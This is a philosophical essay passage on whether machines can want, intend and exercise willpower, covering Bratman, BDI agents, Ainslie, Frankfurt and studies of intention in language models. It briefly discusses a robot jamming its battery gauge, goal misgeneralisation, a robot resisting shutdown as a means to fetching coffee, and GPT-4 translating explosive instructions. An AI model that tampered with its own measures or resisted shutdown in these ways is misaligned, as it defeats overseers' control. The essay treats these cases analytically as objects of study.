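Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, argued in 2005 that staying alive isn't quite enough. If the only difference that mattered were between being alive and being dead, no living state would be better for an organism than any other. He thought the organism must also be able to detect that it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and act before it reaches them. On this view, a bacterium that swims away from a poison has a stake in what happens to it, even though it presumably feels nothing.

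In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers build machines with a stake of this kind. Their robots would be made partly of soft materials full of sensors, so that they could be damaged and could detect the damage. Such a robot would have to keep its internal conditions within the range in which it can continue to work. Man and Damasio thought this could give it a source of motivation and a way of evaluating its own behaviour that resembles feeling. They had no working machine of this kind to test.

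### Reward as the reduction of need

In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin worked out how a learner could calculate its reward from its needs instead of receiving it from outside. Each bodily quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a level h and an ideal level h*, called a setpoint. The further the quantities are from their setpoints, the greater the overall need, or drive, D. In a simple version,

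D = Σ (h* − h)²

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the robot's battery has a setpoint of 10 units. At a level of 4, the drive is 6² = 36. Charging by 2 units reduces it to 4² = 16, so the reward is 20. If the battery is at 8, the same charge reduces the drive from 4 to 0, so the reward is only 4. If the battery is full, overcharging it by 2 units gives a reward of −4. The formula explains why food is worth more to a hungry person, and why too much of it can be unpleasant.

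It also handles conflicts between needs. Suppose charging from 4 to 6 heats the motor from 1 degree above its ideal temperature to 3 degrees above. The drive falls from 36 + 1 to 16 + 9, so the reward is 12 instead of the 20 it would have been if the motor's temperature hadn't changed. The robot also can't gain reward by draining its battery just to recharge it. It would lose 32 points by running the battery down from 8 to 4 and gain 32 by charging it back up, and with discounting it would lose overall because the gain comes later.

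Engineers can put this reward into the equation for the prediction error, and the robot will then learn to look after itself. Haas mentions a proposal by the researchers Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that extends the idea beyond the body. The natural world doesn't supply points as a video game does, so a brain must generate its own rewards. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also develop setpoints for things like getting married or going to graduate school, and find it rewarding to get closer to them.

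An enactivist will not accept that the formula alone creates a stake. A programmer could run the same equations in a simulation, where "battery" just names a number and nothing stops working when it reaches zero. Even in a real robot, the engineers chose the setpoints. If the robot can jam its battery gauge at 10, its calculated need disappears while the battery runs flat.

### Parts that care

The jammed gauge illustrates a weakness that *Desire homuncularism* finds in any system with one central goal. The paper develops Dennett's late suggestion, inspired by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, that a mind can really care about things only if it is made of parts that care in simpler ways.

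The argument compares a corporation with a volunteer club. When a corporation replaces an employee, it goes on maximising profit. A club's aims come from what its members want, so they change when members join or leave. The corporation's goal is also easier to fake, since someone can make the profits look good by altering a spreadsheet. Fooling the club would require fooling each member about whatever that member cares about. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that AlphaGo resembles the corporation. It has an elaborate model of the game, but its goal is about as simple as a thermostat's.

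This plausibly explains why some goals are more firmly tied to the world than others, but it explains caring less convincingly. A chess player who gives up friends and sleep for one title has a very centralised goal, and she clearly cares about it. The requirement that the parts care also has to stop somewhere. In Deacon's simplest case, two physical processes help to keep each other going, and neither cares about anything. If caring can begin with parts like that, it isn't obvious why a whole machine with the right organisation would need caring parts. In any case, *Desire homuncularism* holds that nothing in principle stops a non-biological system from having the required organisation.

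### Goals that evolution installed

People didn't choose to like sugar, fear heights or love their children. Evolution gave them these tendencies, and parents, teachers and neighbours added others. If a goal that comes from outside doesn't count as one's own, people have hardly any goals of their own.

Dennett made this point in 1987 with a story about someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century. She has herself frozen and builds a robot to keep her capsule safe for hundreds of years. She can't foresee what the robot will meet, so she lets it learn, plan and set its own subsidiary goals. A critic may insist that all the robot's purposes are really hers. But evolution built human bodies, in a similar sense, to carry genes into the future. By the critic's reasoning, human purposes, including Anna's when she goes swimming, would really belong to the genes, and nobody thinks they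 do.

One reply is that evolution has no intentions, so it can't own Anna's goals, whereas the engineers have intentions and can own the robot's. This is a real difference, but it's hard to see why it should determine what the robot wants. If Anna's parents took her to the pool every week to make her love swimming, and she came to love it, her love would fulfil their intention and still be hers. Deliberate shaping may matter more to whether she is responsible for what she does, which is a separate dispute.

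Another reply is that people can turn against what evolution "designed" them for, as when they use contraception. Machines depart from their designers' aims too. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program trained on a video game with a reward for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, so it had learned a goal that its makers had neither intended nor rewarded.

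Calling this a will would be rash, because the program had never had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level and didn't reject one in favour of the other. But the result counts against Samuel's claim that a machine's apparent intentions are always the programmer's own or follow from them. The programmers supplied the reward and the training, but the program acquired an aim that they had not intended and could not have inferred from their own instructions.

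### Revision, loss and history

Perhaps a goal becomes one's own when one can give it up. A man who has always wanted to be a surgeon may decide at forty that the ambition was never worth it. The delivery robot can abandon the bridge, but it can't decide that deliveries are pointless. Engineers could add a component that replaces its final goal, but if the component replaces goals that score badly by some further standard, that standard is now the final goal. If the component has no standard, the replacement is random, like Hill's change to a symbol.

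The surgeon faces the same choice. He judges his ambition by other things he cares about, such as his family or his health, and he didn't choose to care about those from nowhere. Unlike the robot, he has several concerns and can judge each by the others. A machine could have this too. Babies and rats want things without being able to revise their final goals, so being able to revise them has more to do with having a will than with wanting.

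Unlike present delivery robots, animals have something to lose, which explains why outcomes can be good or bad for them. But people want many things that do nothing for their survival. Someone may want a stranger's child to recover, or give her life for a cause, and these are among the clearest cases of wanting. An enactivist can say that only a creature with needs could ever come to want such things. That is a claim about how wanting develops, and it needs more support than the fact that all the known examples are alive. A delivery robot with a body it had to maintain would have a stake in keeping its battery charged, but that alone would not give it a stake in delivering the parcel.

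The remaining candidate is history, and the philosopher Donald Davidson's swampman is a useful test of it. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a perfect replica of a living person. If the replica is of Anna, it walks to her kitchen, looks for chocolate and is annoyed that the flatmate has eaten it, even though it has never learned anything. Butlin accepts that on his theory such a creature would not be an agent at first, and he thinks this is correct.

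Most people would probably find it easier to believe that the replica wants chocolate than that it doesn't. A functionalist will agree, since all the causes and effects are in place from the first moment. Butlin's view is more appealing for machines, where the mimic and the robot it copies can behave alike for different reasons. But the two robots probably differ inside as well. The original stores values that depend on the results of its actions, while the mimic may only match situations with actions. If so, an engineer could tell them apart without knowing where they came from, and would find that the original can adjust to a new reward in ways the mimic can't.

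## Intending: being committed to a plan

A delivery robot that recalculates its route with every traffic report may keep turning around and never reach the house. The philosopher Michael Bratman would say that such a robot has no intentions, and that more beliefs and desires would not give it any.

Many philosophers had tried to explain intention as a combination of belief and desire, an approach Bratman (1984) calls the desire-belief model in *Two Faces of Intention*. On this model, Anna intentionally raises her arm to hail a taxi if she wants a taxi, believes that raising her arm will get her one, and raises it because of that desire and belief. But people can also intend now to do something next week, before there is any action to explain. Bratman (1987) started from these intentions for the future and treated them as parts of plans.

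A person who intends to do something has settled on doing it. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both. Once he intends to do one of them, he normally doesn't reconsider unless something relevant changes.

Finally, someone who intends to do something has to work out how to do it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He has to work out how to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules the limousine out. That leaves a taxi or a bus, and he compares their speed, convenience and cost. He still weighs costs and benefits, but his earlier intentions determine which problem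 he is solving and which options he considers.

Bratman gives two reasons why people don't leave every decision until the last moment. Thinking takes time, which they may not have when they need to act. They also have to coordinate with other people and with their own later activities. For example, Bratman's wife can only meet him at the airport if he has decided when he is coming.

### Two equally good routes

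Suppose Anna is going to walk to a friend's house on Saturday and likes the park and the main road equally, so she can't choose between them by calculation. On Monday she settles on the park. She still likes both routes as much as before, but she arranges to meet Tom at the park gate and stops thinking about the main road.

A defender of the desire-belief model can point out that the arrangement with Tom gives Anna a reason to prefer the park, but that doesn't explain why she suggested the park gate to him in the first place. The defender could better reply that she suggested it because she already believed she would walk through the park. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, argue that an intention is a belief of this kind, based on reasoning about what to do. But Anna's only evidence that she will choose the park is that she has settled on it. Even if intentions are beliefs,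 they are unusual ones, and a list of her desires and other beliefs would leave them out.

A robot can break a tie between two options by tossing a coin, but only if it treats the result as settled. If it tosses again whenever it recalculates, its plan may change, so nobody can rely on meeting it at the park gate.

### When to think again

Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one knows now. If that view turns out to be wrong, he saw no general reason to act on it. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out the effort of thinking again. Suppose Anna learns on Friday that there will be a street market on the main road. Switching would gain her 2 points, but she would lose 3 by having to rethink the walk and find a new meeting place. She would change her mind if she reconsidered, but reconsidering isn't worth it.

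Anna usually can't know this without doing much of the thinking she is trying to avoid. Bratman therefore says people rely on habits of reconsideration, which are reasonable if they serve people's desires well enough in the long run. So it can be reasonable for Anna to carry out her plan even though she would reasonably have dropped it if she had stopped to think.

An economist might reply that this is still the cost-benefit account, with the effort of thinking counted too. Bratman would partly agree, because he thinks practical rationality ultimately consists in satisfying rational desires. But on his theory, costs and benefits justify Anna's habit even though she doesn't calculate them each time she follows it. If he is right, people often act without estimating the value of each option and choosing the best, and are better off for it.

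However, intentions can't justify every action. If deciding to do something gave Anna a reason to do it, she could make a foolish walk through a thunderstorm sensible by deciding to take it. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons*, concludes that intentions don't provide reasons but do require consistency. If Anna intends to take the walk and believes that she needs boots for it, she must either intend to get boots or give up the walk. But if the walk is pointless, she still has no reason to get boots.

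### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case in which it pays to intend something but not to do it. In Bratman's version, which *Bratman on Intending* quotes, a billionaire will pay Anna on Tuesday if on Monday she intends to drink a disgusting but non-lethal toxin on Wednesday. She doesn't have to drink it. Kavka made the prize $1 million and had the toxin cause a day of painful illness. Suppose that avoiding the illness is worth $10,000 to Anna:

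| What Anna does | Result |
|---|---|
| Intends to drink, then drinks | $990,000 |
| Intends to drink, then doesn't | $1,000,000 |
| Never intends to drink | $0 |

If forming an intention were an ordinary option, she would pick the second row. But she knows on Monday that by Wednesday the question of the money will already be settled, and that drinking will only make her ill. Since she expects not to drink, it is hard to see how she could intend to. She may badly want the intention, but wanting it is not enough to form it. People normally seem able to form an intention only for reasons that favour the action itself.

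In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff quotes David Gauthier, who held that a commitment can be rational even if carrying it out makes one's life go worse from then on. Gauthier's test is whether making the commitment and carrying it out is better than never making it. By this test, Anna should intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, since $990,000 is better than nothing. His critics find it odd to drink a toxin on Wednesday for money that is already in the bank.

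Whether an entry on a robot's list of intentions is an intention depends on how it affects the rest of the program. Suppose the robot in the puzzle writes "drink" on its list on Monday but was always going to delete it on Tuesday night. The entry was never going to control what the robot did, so the billionaire could fairly refuse to pay. If the robot instead locks the entry so that it can't delete it, it will get the money and also drink.

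### A program with intentions

Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory because machines also have limited time to think. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in formal logic. In their definition, an agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to be true, believes it isn't true yet, and will keep the goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. An agent intends an action, roughly, if it has a persistent goal of knowingly doing it. In a less strict version, the agent also drops the goal when its original reason no longer holds.

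In 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff instead treated intention as a basic state alongside belief and desire. Programs of this type have a belief-desire-intention architecture and repeat the same cycle.

Suppose it is two o'clock. The delivery robot intends to bring Anna her parcel by 2.40 and to collect another parcel from a shop that closes at 2.20. It was planning to cross the bridge.

1. **Update beliefs.** The robot's camera shows barriers on the bridge, so the robot records that the bridge is closed. It drops its plan to cross there but still intends to deliver the parcel.
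2. **Generate options.** It finds three other routes, by the ford, the footbridge and the ring road.
3. **Filter them by current intentions.** The ford would use the least battery, but the robot would reach the shop after closing time. It rejects the ford without scoring it.
4. **Commit.** The footbridge scores 6 and the ring road 5, so the robot adds the footbridge to its intentions. It now has to work out which street to take to get there.
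5. **Act.** It drives the first stretch.
6. **Reconsider under stated conditions.** The robot will think again if it has delivered the parcel, if the footbridge turns out to be blocked, or if Anna cancels her order. A new report raises the ring road's score to 6.5, but none of these conditions holds, so it drives on.

A robot that only recalculated would have turned round at the last step. But the filter might have ruled out the ford even if it was so much better that it was worth abandoning the other parcel. A 1988 design by Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack therefore let exceptional options override the filter.

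*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) objects to Bratman's view that an agent first settles on an end and then thinks about means. It draws on reinforcement learners that plan by simulating their actions in a model of the world. Such an agent can't tell how good an end is until it has simulated the ways of reaching it. This is plausible for many choices, such as whether a drink is worth the walk to the kitchen. But after the simulation, the agent must still either stick to the result or run the simulation again at every step, so the need for stability remains.

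### Bold and cautious agents

David Kinny and Georgeff published experiments in 1991 that measured when commitment helps an agent. In their simulated world, holes appeared on a grid and later vanished, and an agent scored points by reaching a hole in time. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before choosing again, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step.

Suppose a hole is ten steps away, a step takes one second and planning takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 seconds. The cautious agent plans ten times and needs 30 seconds, so it will miss a hole that lasts 20 seconds. But if the hole vanishes after 5 seconds, the cautious agent soon notices and picks another, while the bold one keeps going to where the hole was.

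The experiments showed the same trade-off. Bold agents scored better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, but worse when it changed fast. Caution lowered scores more when planning took longer. Bold agents improved if they dropped a plan as soon as its target vanished, much as the delivery robot does when it finds a route blocked.

Bratman conjectures that engineers may judge a machine's habits of reconsidering plans entirely by their overall results. He is more cautious about judging people this way. Someone who has stopped to think and sees that her plan is bad would be foolish to follow it just because sticking to plans usually works for her.

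### More than a label?

Engineers have evidently programmed something that critics said calculation leaves out. But the robot might only have a data structure labelled "intention", and McDermott's renaming test showed that the label proves nothing. Whatever the entries in that structure are called, the robot uses them to rule out options, look for means and stick to its plan. A functionalist can say that this is most of what intending is. The robot's intentions are crude because its programmers fixed the conditions for reconsidering them, though people didn't design most of their own habits either.

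Some philosophers doubt that intending is an inner state at all. *Disjunctivism about Intending* argues that acting with the intention of delivering a parcel means either delivering it intentionally or failing in some way to do so, and that the two cases share no state of intention. If that is right, no list in a program could be an intention. The view is harder to apply to Anna, who on Monday intends to walk through the park on Saturday and hasn't yet done anything that could fail.

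### Asking why

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe started from intentional action instead of plans. In her view, an action is intentional if the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the person's reason, applies to it. The question doesn't apply if the person didn't know she was doing it. An action can therefore be intentional under one description but not another. If Anna knows that she is watering her plants but not that she is dripping on a neighbour, she is watering the plants intentionally but not wetting the neighbour intentionally.

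Anscombe added that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. Anna doesn't have to watch her hands to know that she is watering the plants. People also know without looking when a muscle jerks as they fall asleep, but the jerk is involuntary, and they can't know what caused it without observation.

Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, describes Anscombe's comparison of a shopper who has a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket.

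If someone asked the delivery robot why it was turning left, it could answer that it was heading for the footbridge, and if asked why it was going there, that it was delivering a parcel. It can read these answers from its plan without observing its wheels, and if the wheels drift it corrects them, as the shopper corrects his basket. But engineers could also build a robot that watches its own movements and makes up a likely reason for them, like the detective. Both robots might give the same answers, so to tell them apart we have to find out how each one produces its answers.

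In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic planted representations of known concepts in a model's internal activity, and the model could sometimes notice and name them. In one experiment, they inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to claim the word as its own if they had also planted the matching concept in its earlier activity. The model therefore seems to have consulted its earlier states as well as the text, though this ability was unreliable. The result also shows how outsiders could make a model claim an intention it never formed.

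### A causal definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention meant to be applied to AI systems. It covers the intention with which an agent acts, rather than an intention for the future. The idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would not need to act as it does if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

Suppose an agent follows policy π, a rule for what to do, when it could have followed another policy π′. It intends the outcomes Y if

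EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as π would make it)

and no smaller set of outcomes would make this true. EU is expected utility as the agent sees it. The full definition also picks out the circumstances in which the agent causes the outcomes.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 6 and leaving it alone gives him 0. If he were guaranteed the money either way, he would do better to leave the garage alone, which would give him 10 instead of 6, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed either way, he would still do better to burn the garage, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that the fire will. By the same definition, a robot that resists being switched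 off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because staying on is a means to getting the coffee.

Researchers usually can't observe a system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test: guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help.

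The test can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, or that the mention of C-4 may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

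They also acknowledge that the behavioural version may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts, and they think it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. A thermostat, for example, stops heating if someone guarantees that the room will be warm. The test therefore identifies what a system's behaviour is aimed at, but it doesn't show that the system has settled on anything in Bratman's sense.

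### Planning a rhyme

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for that kind of intention inside language models. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, he lists five marks of intention. An intention directs behaviour rather than describing the world, can concern the near or distant future, and can be more or less abstract. It also involves commitment and guides further planning.

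One of his two candidates is the function vector, a pattern of internal activity that makes a model perform a certain task. Eric Todd and colleagues extracted such a pattern while a model was completing pairs of opposites. When they inserted it into the model as it processed the word "common" alone, the model answered "rare". The pattern looks like a fairly abstract instruction to give the opposite. But *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors extracted from open-ended questions were almost unrelated to those extracted from multiple-choice questions about the same concept, so they may be less abstract than they first seemed.

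The other candidate comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers gave the model Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line. The representation affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, which suggests that Claude was writing towards a chosen ending.

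Williams thinks this is fairly strong evidence of planning but weak evidence of commitment. Representations of other rhymes, such as "habit", were also active and influenced the line. Claude also picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so it might end the same line differently on another run. Someone who intends to go to Denmark has ruled out spending the same week in Thailand, whereas Claude seems only to have been leaning towards "rabbit".

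The random choice of words matters less than the competing rhymes, because a person can also settle on one thing and do another. Williams allows that researchers may yet find a state that settles the choice. Friedman and Duede (2026) consider this kind of search inside a model too fragile unless researchers ground it in behaviour (*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*). Commitment could also lie outside the network. A language agent (a language model with memory and tools) can write down a plan and consult it before each step, much as the delivery robot consults its list.

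### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Even unambiguous words are only sounds or marks until speakers use them with suitable intentions. These intentions needn't be conscious; it is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

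In their view, a language model has no such thought. It processes numbers that stand for pieces of text, and its training rewards it for predicting the next piece. They argue that if it intends anything, it intends to predict text. They add that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is intended. That is true when the word enters the network, but later layers combine it with its context, so the encoding of "bat" in a sentence about caves differs from its encoding in one about cricket.

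Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a word's history can supply its meaning. Someone who picks up the name "Peano" from an unreliable website can refer to the mathematician while knowing nothing true about him, and a model might inherit the name in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name as others do. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so is no longer referring to the emperor. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests instead that the intentions of a model's designers can give its outputs meaning, in which case meaningful text would not show that the model itself intends anything.

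Claude's rhyme is a difficult case for Hattiangadi and Schoubye because an internal representation helps explain why Claude wrote "rabbit", which is close to what they require of Sita. They can reply that the representation is only of a string of letters, not of an animal. But a model could be committed to ending a line with a certain word without meaning anything by it, just as the delivery robot can be committed to crossing the footbridge without using language.

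## Self-control, endorsement and free will

The delivery robot crosses the footbridge even though the ring road's score has risen, but it isn't resisting anything, because its program never checks the new score. People often have to keep to a plan while badly wanting to drop it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has tried to explain this ability in terms of costs and benefits alone.

### Bargaining with later selves

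Ainslie starts with how people value rewards they have to wait for. On his account, a reward of size A that arrives after D days is worth this much now:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The constant k measures how impatient the person is, and the curve that the formula produces is a hyperbola. Suppose that Anna's k is 0.2 and that she can have either £50 in 30 days or £100 in 40 days:

| When Anna compares them | Value of the £50 | Value of the £100 |
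|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the £50 arrives | 50 / 7 = 7.1 | 100 / 9 = 11.1 |
| 5 days before | 50 / 2 = 25 | 100 / 4 = 25 |
| On the day | 50 / 1 = 50 | 100 / 3 = 33.3 |

A month ahead, she plans to wait for the £100. In the last five days she changes her mind, though she has learned nothing new, and on the day she takes the £50.

This couldn't happen if she discounted exponentially, so that each day of waiting took off the same percentage. At 5 per cent a day, the £100 would be worth about 20 per cent more than the £50 however far away the money was. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, plots hyperbolic curves for the value of a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one as the wait for each gets shorter. A review of his 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* applies the idea to someone like the writer John Cheever, who makes plans in the morning and frustrates them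 in the afternoon. He wants to be productive in the evening, but for part of the afternoon he would rather drink, so his problem is how to get through those hours.

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, treats the self as a population whose members bargain with one another. Their situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do worse if everyone cheats. Today's Anna would like to take the £50 and have all the later Annas wait. But if she takes it, she has evidence that she is someone who takes the £50, so the later Annas will have less reason to wait.

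Suppose she faces the same choice every ten days. If she considers only today's choice, the £50 is worth 50 to her and the £100 is worth 33.3, so she takes the £50. If she thinks she will make the next five choices the same way as this one, she compares two series of six rewards. Taking the smaller sum every time is now worth 93.9 to her and waiting every time is worth 95.5, so she waits. With a series of only five, she would still take the £50. The sums and delays are the same as before, but she now treats today's choice as a precedent. Ainslie thinks this is why people prefer clear rules, such as never drinking before dinner, to vague ones. "Just this once" is tempting because it lets people treat today's choice as separate from the series.

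Bratman has objected that a choice can be evidence of what someone will do later without causing it. If Anna is going to hold out next time anyway, she loses nothing by spending today. Ainslie answers that her expectations about herself are one of the causes of what she does later. A dieter who has broken her diet three days running expects to break it on the fourth, and so has less to gain by refusing cake. This seems right for many people, though it works only as long as they keep believing that one lapse matters.

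On this account, the will is not a separate faculty. A programmer could give the delivery robot hyperbolic discounting and a record of its own choices. Its preferences would then be prone to reverse as a reward came closer, but it would also have the means to resist. Ordinary reinforcement learning discounts rewards exponentially, so a standard learner's preferences don't reverse merely because a reward is closer. If resolve is only a way to counter these reversals, a standard learner lacks resolve because it has no such reversals to counter.

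### Willpower as a separate capacity

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks willpower is more than a way of calculating what is at stake. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes a resolution as an intention someone forms to withstand desires she expects to have later. To keep it, she uses a capacity to refuse to reconsider, which takes effort.

Holton points out that temptation often affects judgment as well as desire. A smoker who has decided to quit but reconsiders at a party may honestly conclude that one cigarette would do no harm. Ainslie would have him remind himself how much depends on this cigarette, while Holton thinks he would do better not to think about it at all.

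Part of Holton's evidence came from experiments by Roy Baumeister and his colleagues. In one, published in 1998, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh biscuits. Those who had to eat radishes later gave up on an insoluble puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten sweets lasted about 19. This suggested that willpower tires with use, like a muscle. However, 23 laboratories tested the idea on more than 2,000 people in 2016, using different tasks from the 1998 experiment, and found almost no effect. A second large study in 2021 also found very little. Holton's view has lost some of its best support, although it doesn't require willpower to run out so quickly.

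Ainslie has since allowed for something like Holton's capacity. He distinguishes resolve, which relies on precedent, from suppression, which means keeping attention off the tempting option or reducing its appeal. He adds that successful resolve can become an effortless habit. A critic can reply that someone who no longer feels any urge isn't using willpower, since there is nothing left to resist.

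The two accounts would lead engineers to write different programs, but neither program seems impossible. The robot on the footbridge already refuses to reconsider. For Holton's kind of willpower, it would also need a competing motive that kept pushing it towards the ring road, and a limited resource for holding that motive back. As with pleasure and desire, whether holding out would feel like an effort to the robot is a separate question.

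### Desires about desires

A person can also object to the desire she is resisting. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that this ability distinguishes persons from other creatures that want things. A first-order desire is a desire for something such as a cigarette, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire.

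Frankfurt was mainly interested in a special case that he called a second-order volition, in which someone wants a particular desire to move her to act. He imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to have a desire for the drug but doesn't want that desire to make him take it, so his wish is not a second-order volition.

Frankfurt compared two addicts. Both crave the drug and both also have a desire not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the second desire, and when he gives in to the craving he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The other addict doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called him a wanton, a creature with no second-order volitions, and thought that animals and small children are wantons too. A wanton can still reason carefully about how to get what he wants.

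For Frankfurt, a person has free will if she is free to be moved by the desires she wants to be moved by. An unwilling addict lacks this freedom. The definition doesn't refer to the laws of physics, and Frankfurt thought that a person could be causally determined to have this kind of freedom.

If the delivery robot has desires, it looks like a wanton. Suppose its battery is low and it has a parcel on board. The program scores charging at 6 and delivering at 7, so the robot delivers. If the scores had been reversed, it would have charged. No part of the program deals with which desire ought to win.

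The engineers could add a second layer that records how often the robot arrives late because it stopped to save its battery, and gives battery-saving less weight if that happens too often. The robot could then be rather like the unwilling addict, with one part of its program working against a motive that still controls its wheels.

Gary Watson questioned this kind of remedy in "Free Agency" (1975). A second-order desire is still a desire, so it isn't clear why it should count as the person's own more than the craving does. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. If he needs a third-order desire to settle that, the same question arises about the third. The robot's second layer is another set of numbers, and a programmer could as easily have made the delivery score depend on the battery.

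Frankfurt first answered that a person can commit herself so decisively to a desire that further questions have no point. In 1992 he said that she needs to be satisfied with it, meaning that she has no inclination to change it. This stops the regress because satisfaction isn't another desire. But a robot with no third layer never has an inclination to change its second, and it would be odd to credit it with a will for that reason. Frankfurt did say that the satisfaction must come from understanding one's own state of mind, which excludes the simple robot and perhaps some contented people.

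Watson proposed separating what people want from what they value. His example is a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but sees no value in doing so. Watson held that a person acts freely when what she values determines what she does. This gives the robot's second layer a clearer job, judging what is worth doing rather than ranking the robot's motives. It also raises again the dispute over what it takes for something to seem good to a system, rather than just get a high number.

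The regress shows that adding layers isn't enough to stop a system from being a wanton. It doesn't show that machines can't endorse or reject their desires, because people have to stop the regress somewhere too.

### Where the agent comes in

David Velleman, in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), had a more general complaint about explaining actions by desires and beliefs. In the usual account, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement. Velleman objected that in this account the person takes no part in the process and is only the place where it happens.

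In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks annoy him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that over the previous weeks his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made him speak sharply. His desires caused an intention, which caused his words, yet he may well feel that the resolution was speaking rather than him.

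Velleman tried to explain the agent's part in action by asking what job the agent does. He found it mysterious to say that a person can start a chain of causes without anything in her mind causing her to do so. On his account, when someone acts in the full sense, she considers which of her motives give her good reasons before they lead to behaviour, and adds her support to those that do. Velleman concluded that anything in the mind that does this job can count as the agent's contribution, and he proposed that it is a motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

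Suppose a smoker's craving has a strength of 7 and his wish to stay healthy a strength of 5. If only these strengths mattered, he would smoke. But he can see that health gives him the better reason. If his desire to act in accordance with reasons has a strength of 3, it raises his wish to stay healthy to 8, which outweighs the craving. He behaves as Holton's smoker does, but Velleman explains the behavior by another desire.

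Velleman also had an answer to Watson's question about authority. A person can step back from a craving and ask whether to act on it. If she tries to do the same with her desire to act for reasons, she has to look for reasons, which is already acting on that desire. So it is the one motive she can't disown while deciding what to do. Someone in a deep depression may see excellent reasons to get up and be unmoved by them. Velleman could say that this person's agency is weakened, which is close to how people with depression often describe their condition.

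Since the answer is functional, a machine could in principle satisfy it. The delivery robot doesn't, because its program compares scores without treating anything as a reason. Radio Man's case suggests that this ability would be hard to add. He can work out how to reach the radios, but he sees nothing that counts in favour of turning them on. A component that added 3 points to the better-supported motive would first have to identify which motive was better supported.

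### Searle's gap

Searle thought that no further motive could do the agent's part in acting. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), he described what he called the gap. When people deliberate, they don't experience their reasons as enough to settle what they will do. They still have to decide, and then they have to start. If the action takes a long time, like learning a language, they also have to keep making themselves continue.

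A voter might have five reasons for supporting a candidate but vote for him because of only one, such as his policy on schools, and be aware that the other four played no part. Searle took this to show that a reason is effective only because she acts on it. He concluded that there must be a conscious self that acts and can't be replaced by any collection of beliefs and desires.

The robot's program has no such gap. Once the main road scores 7 and the park 6, the robot takes the main road. Making it pick the park at random one time in ten would loosen the connection between scores and choice, but picking at random is not acting on a reason.

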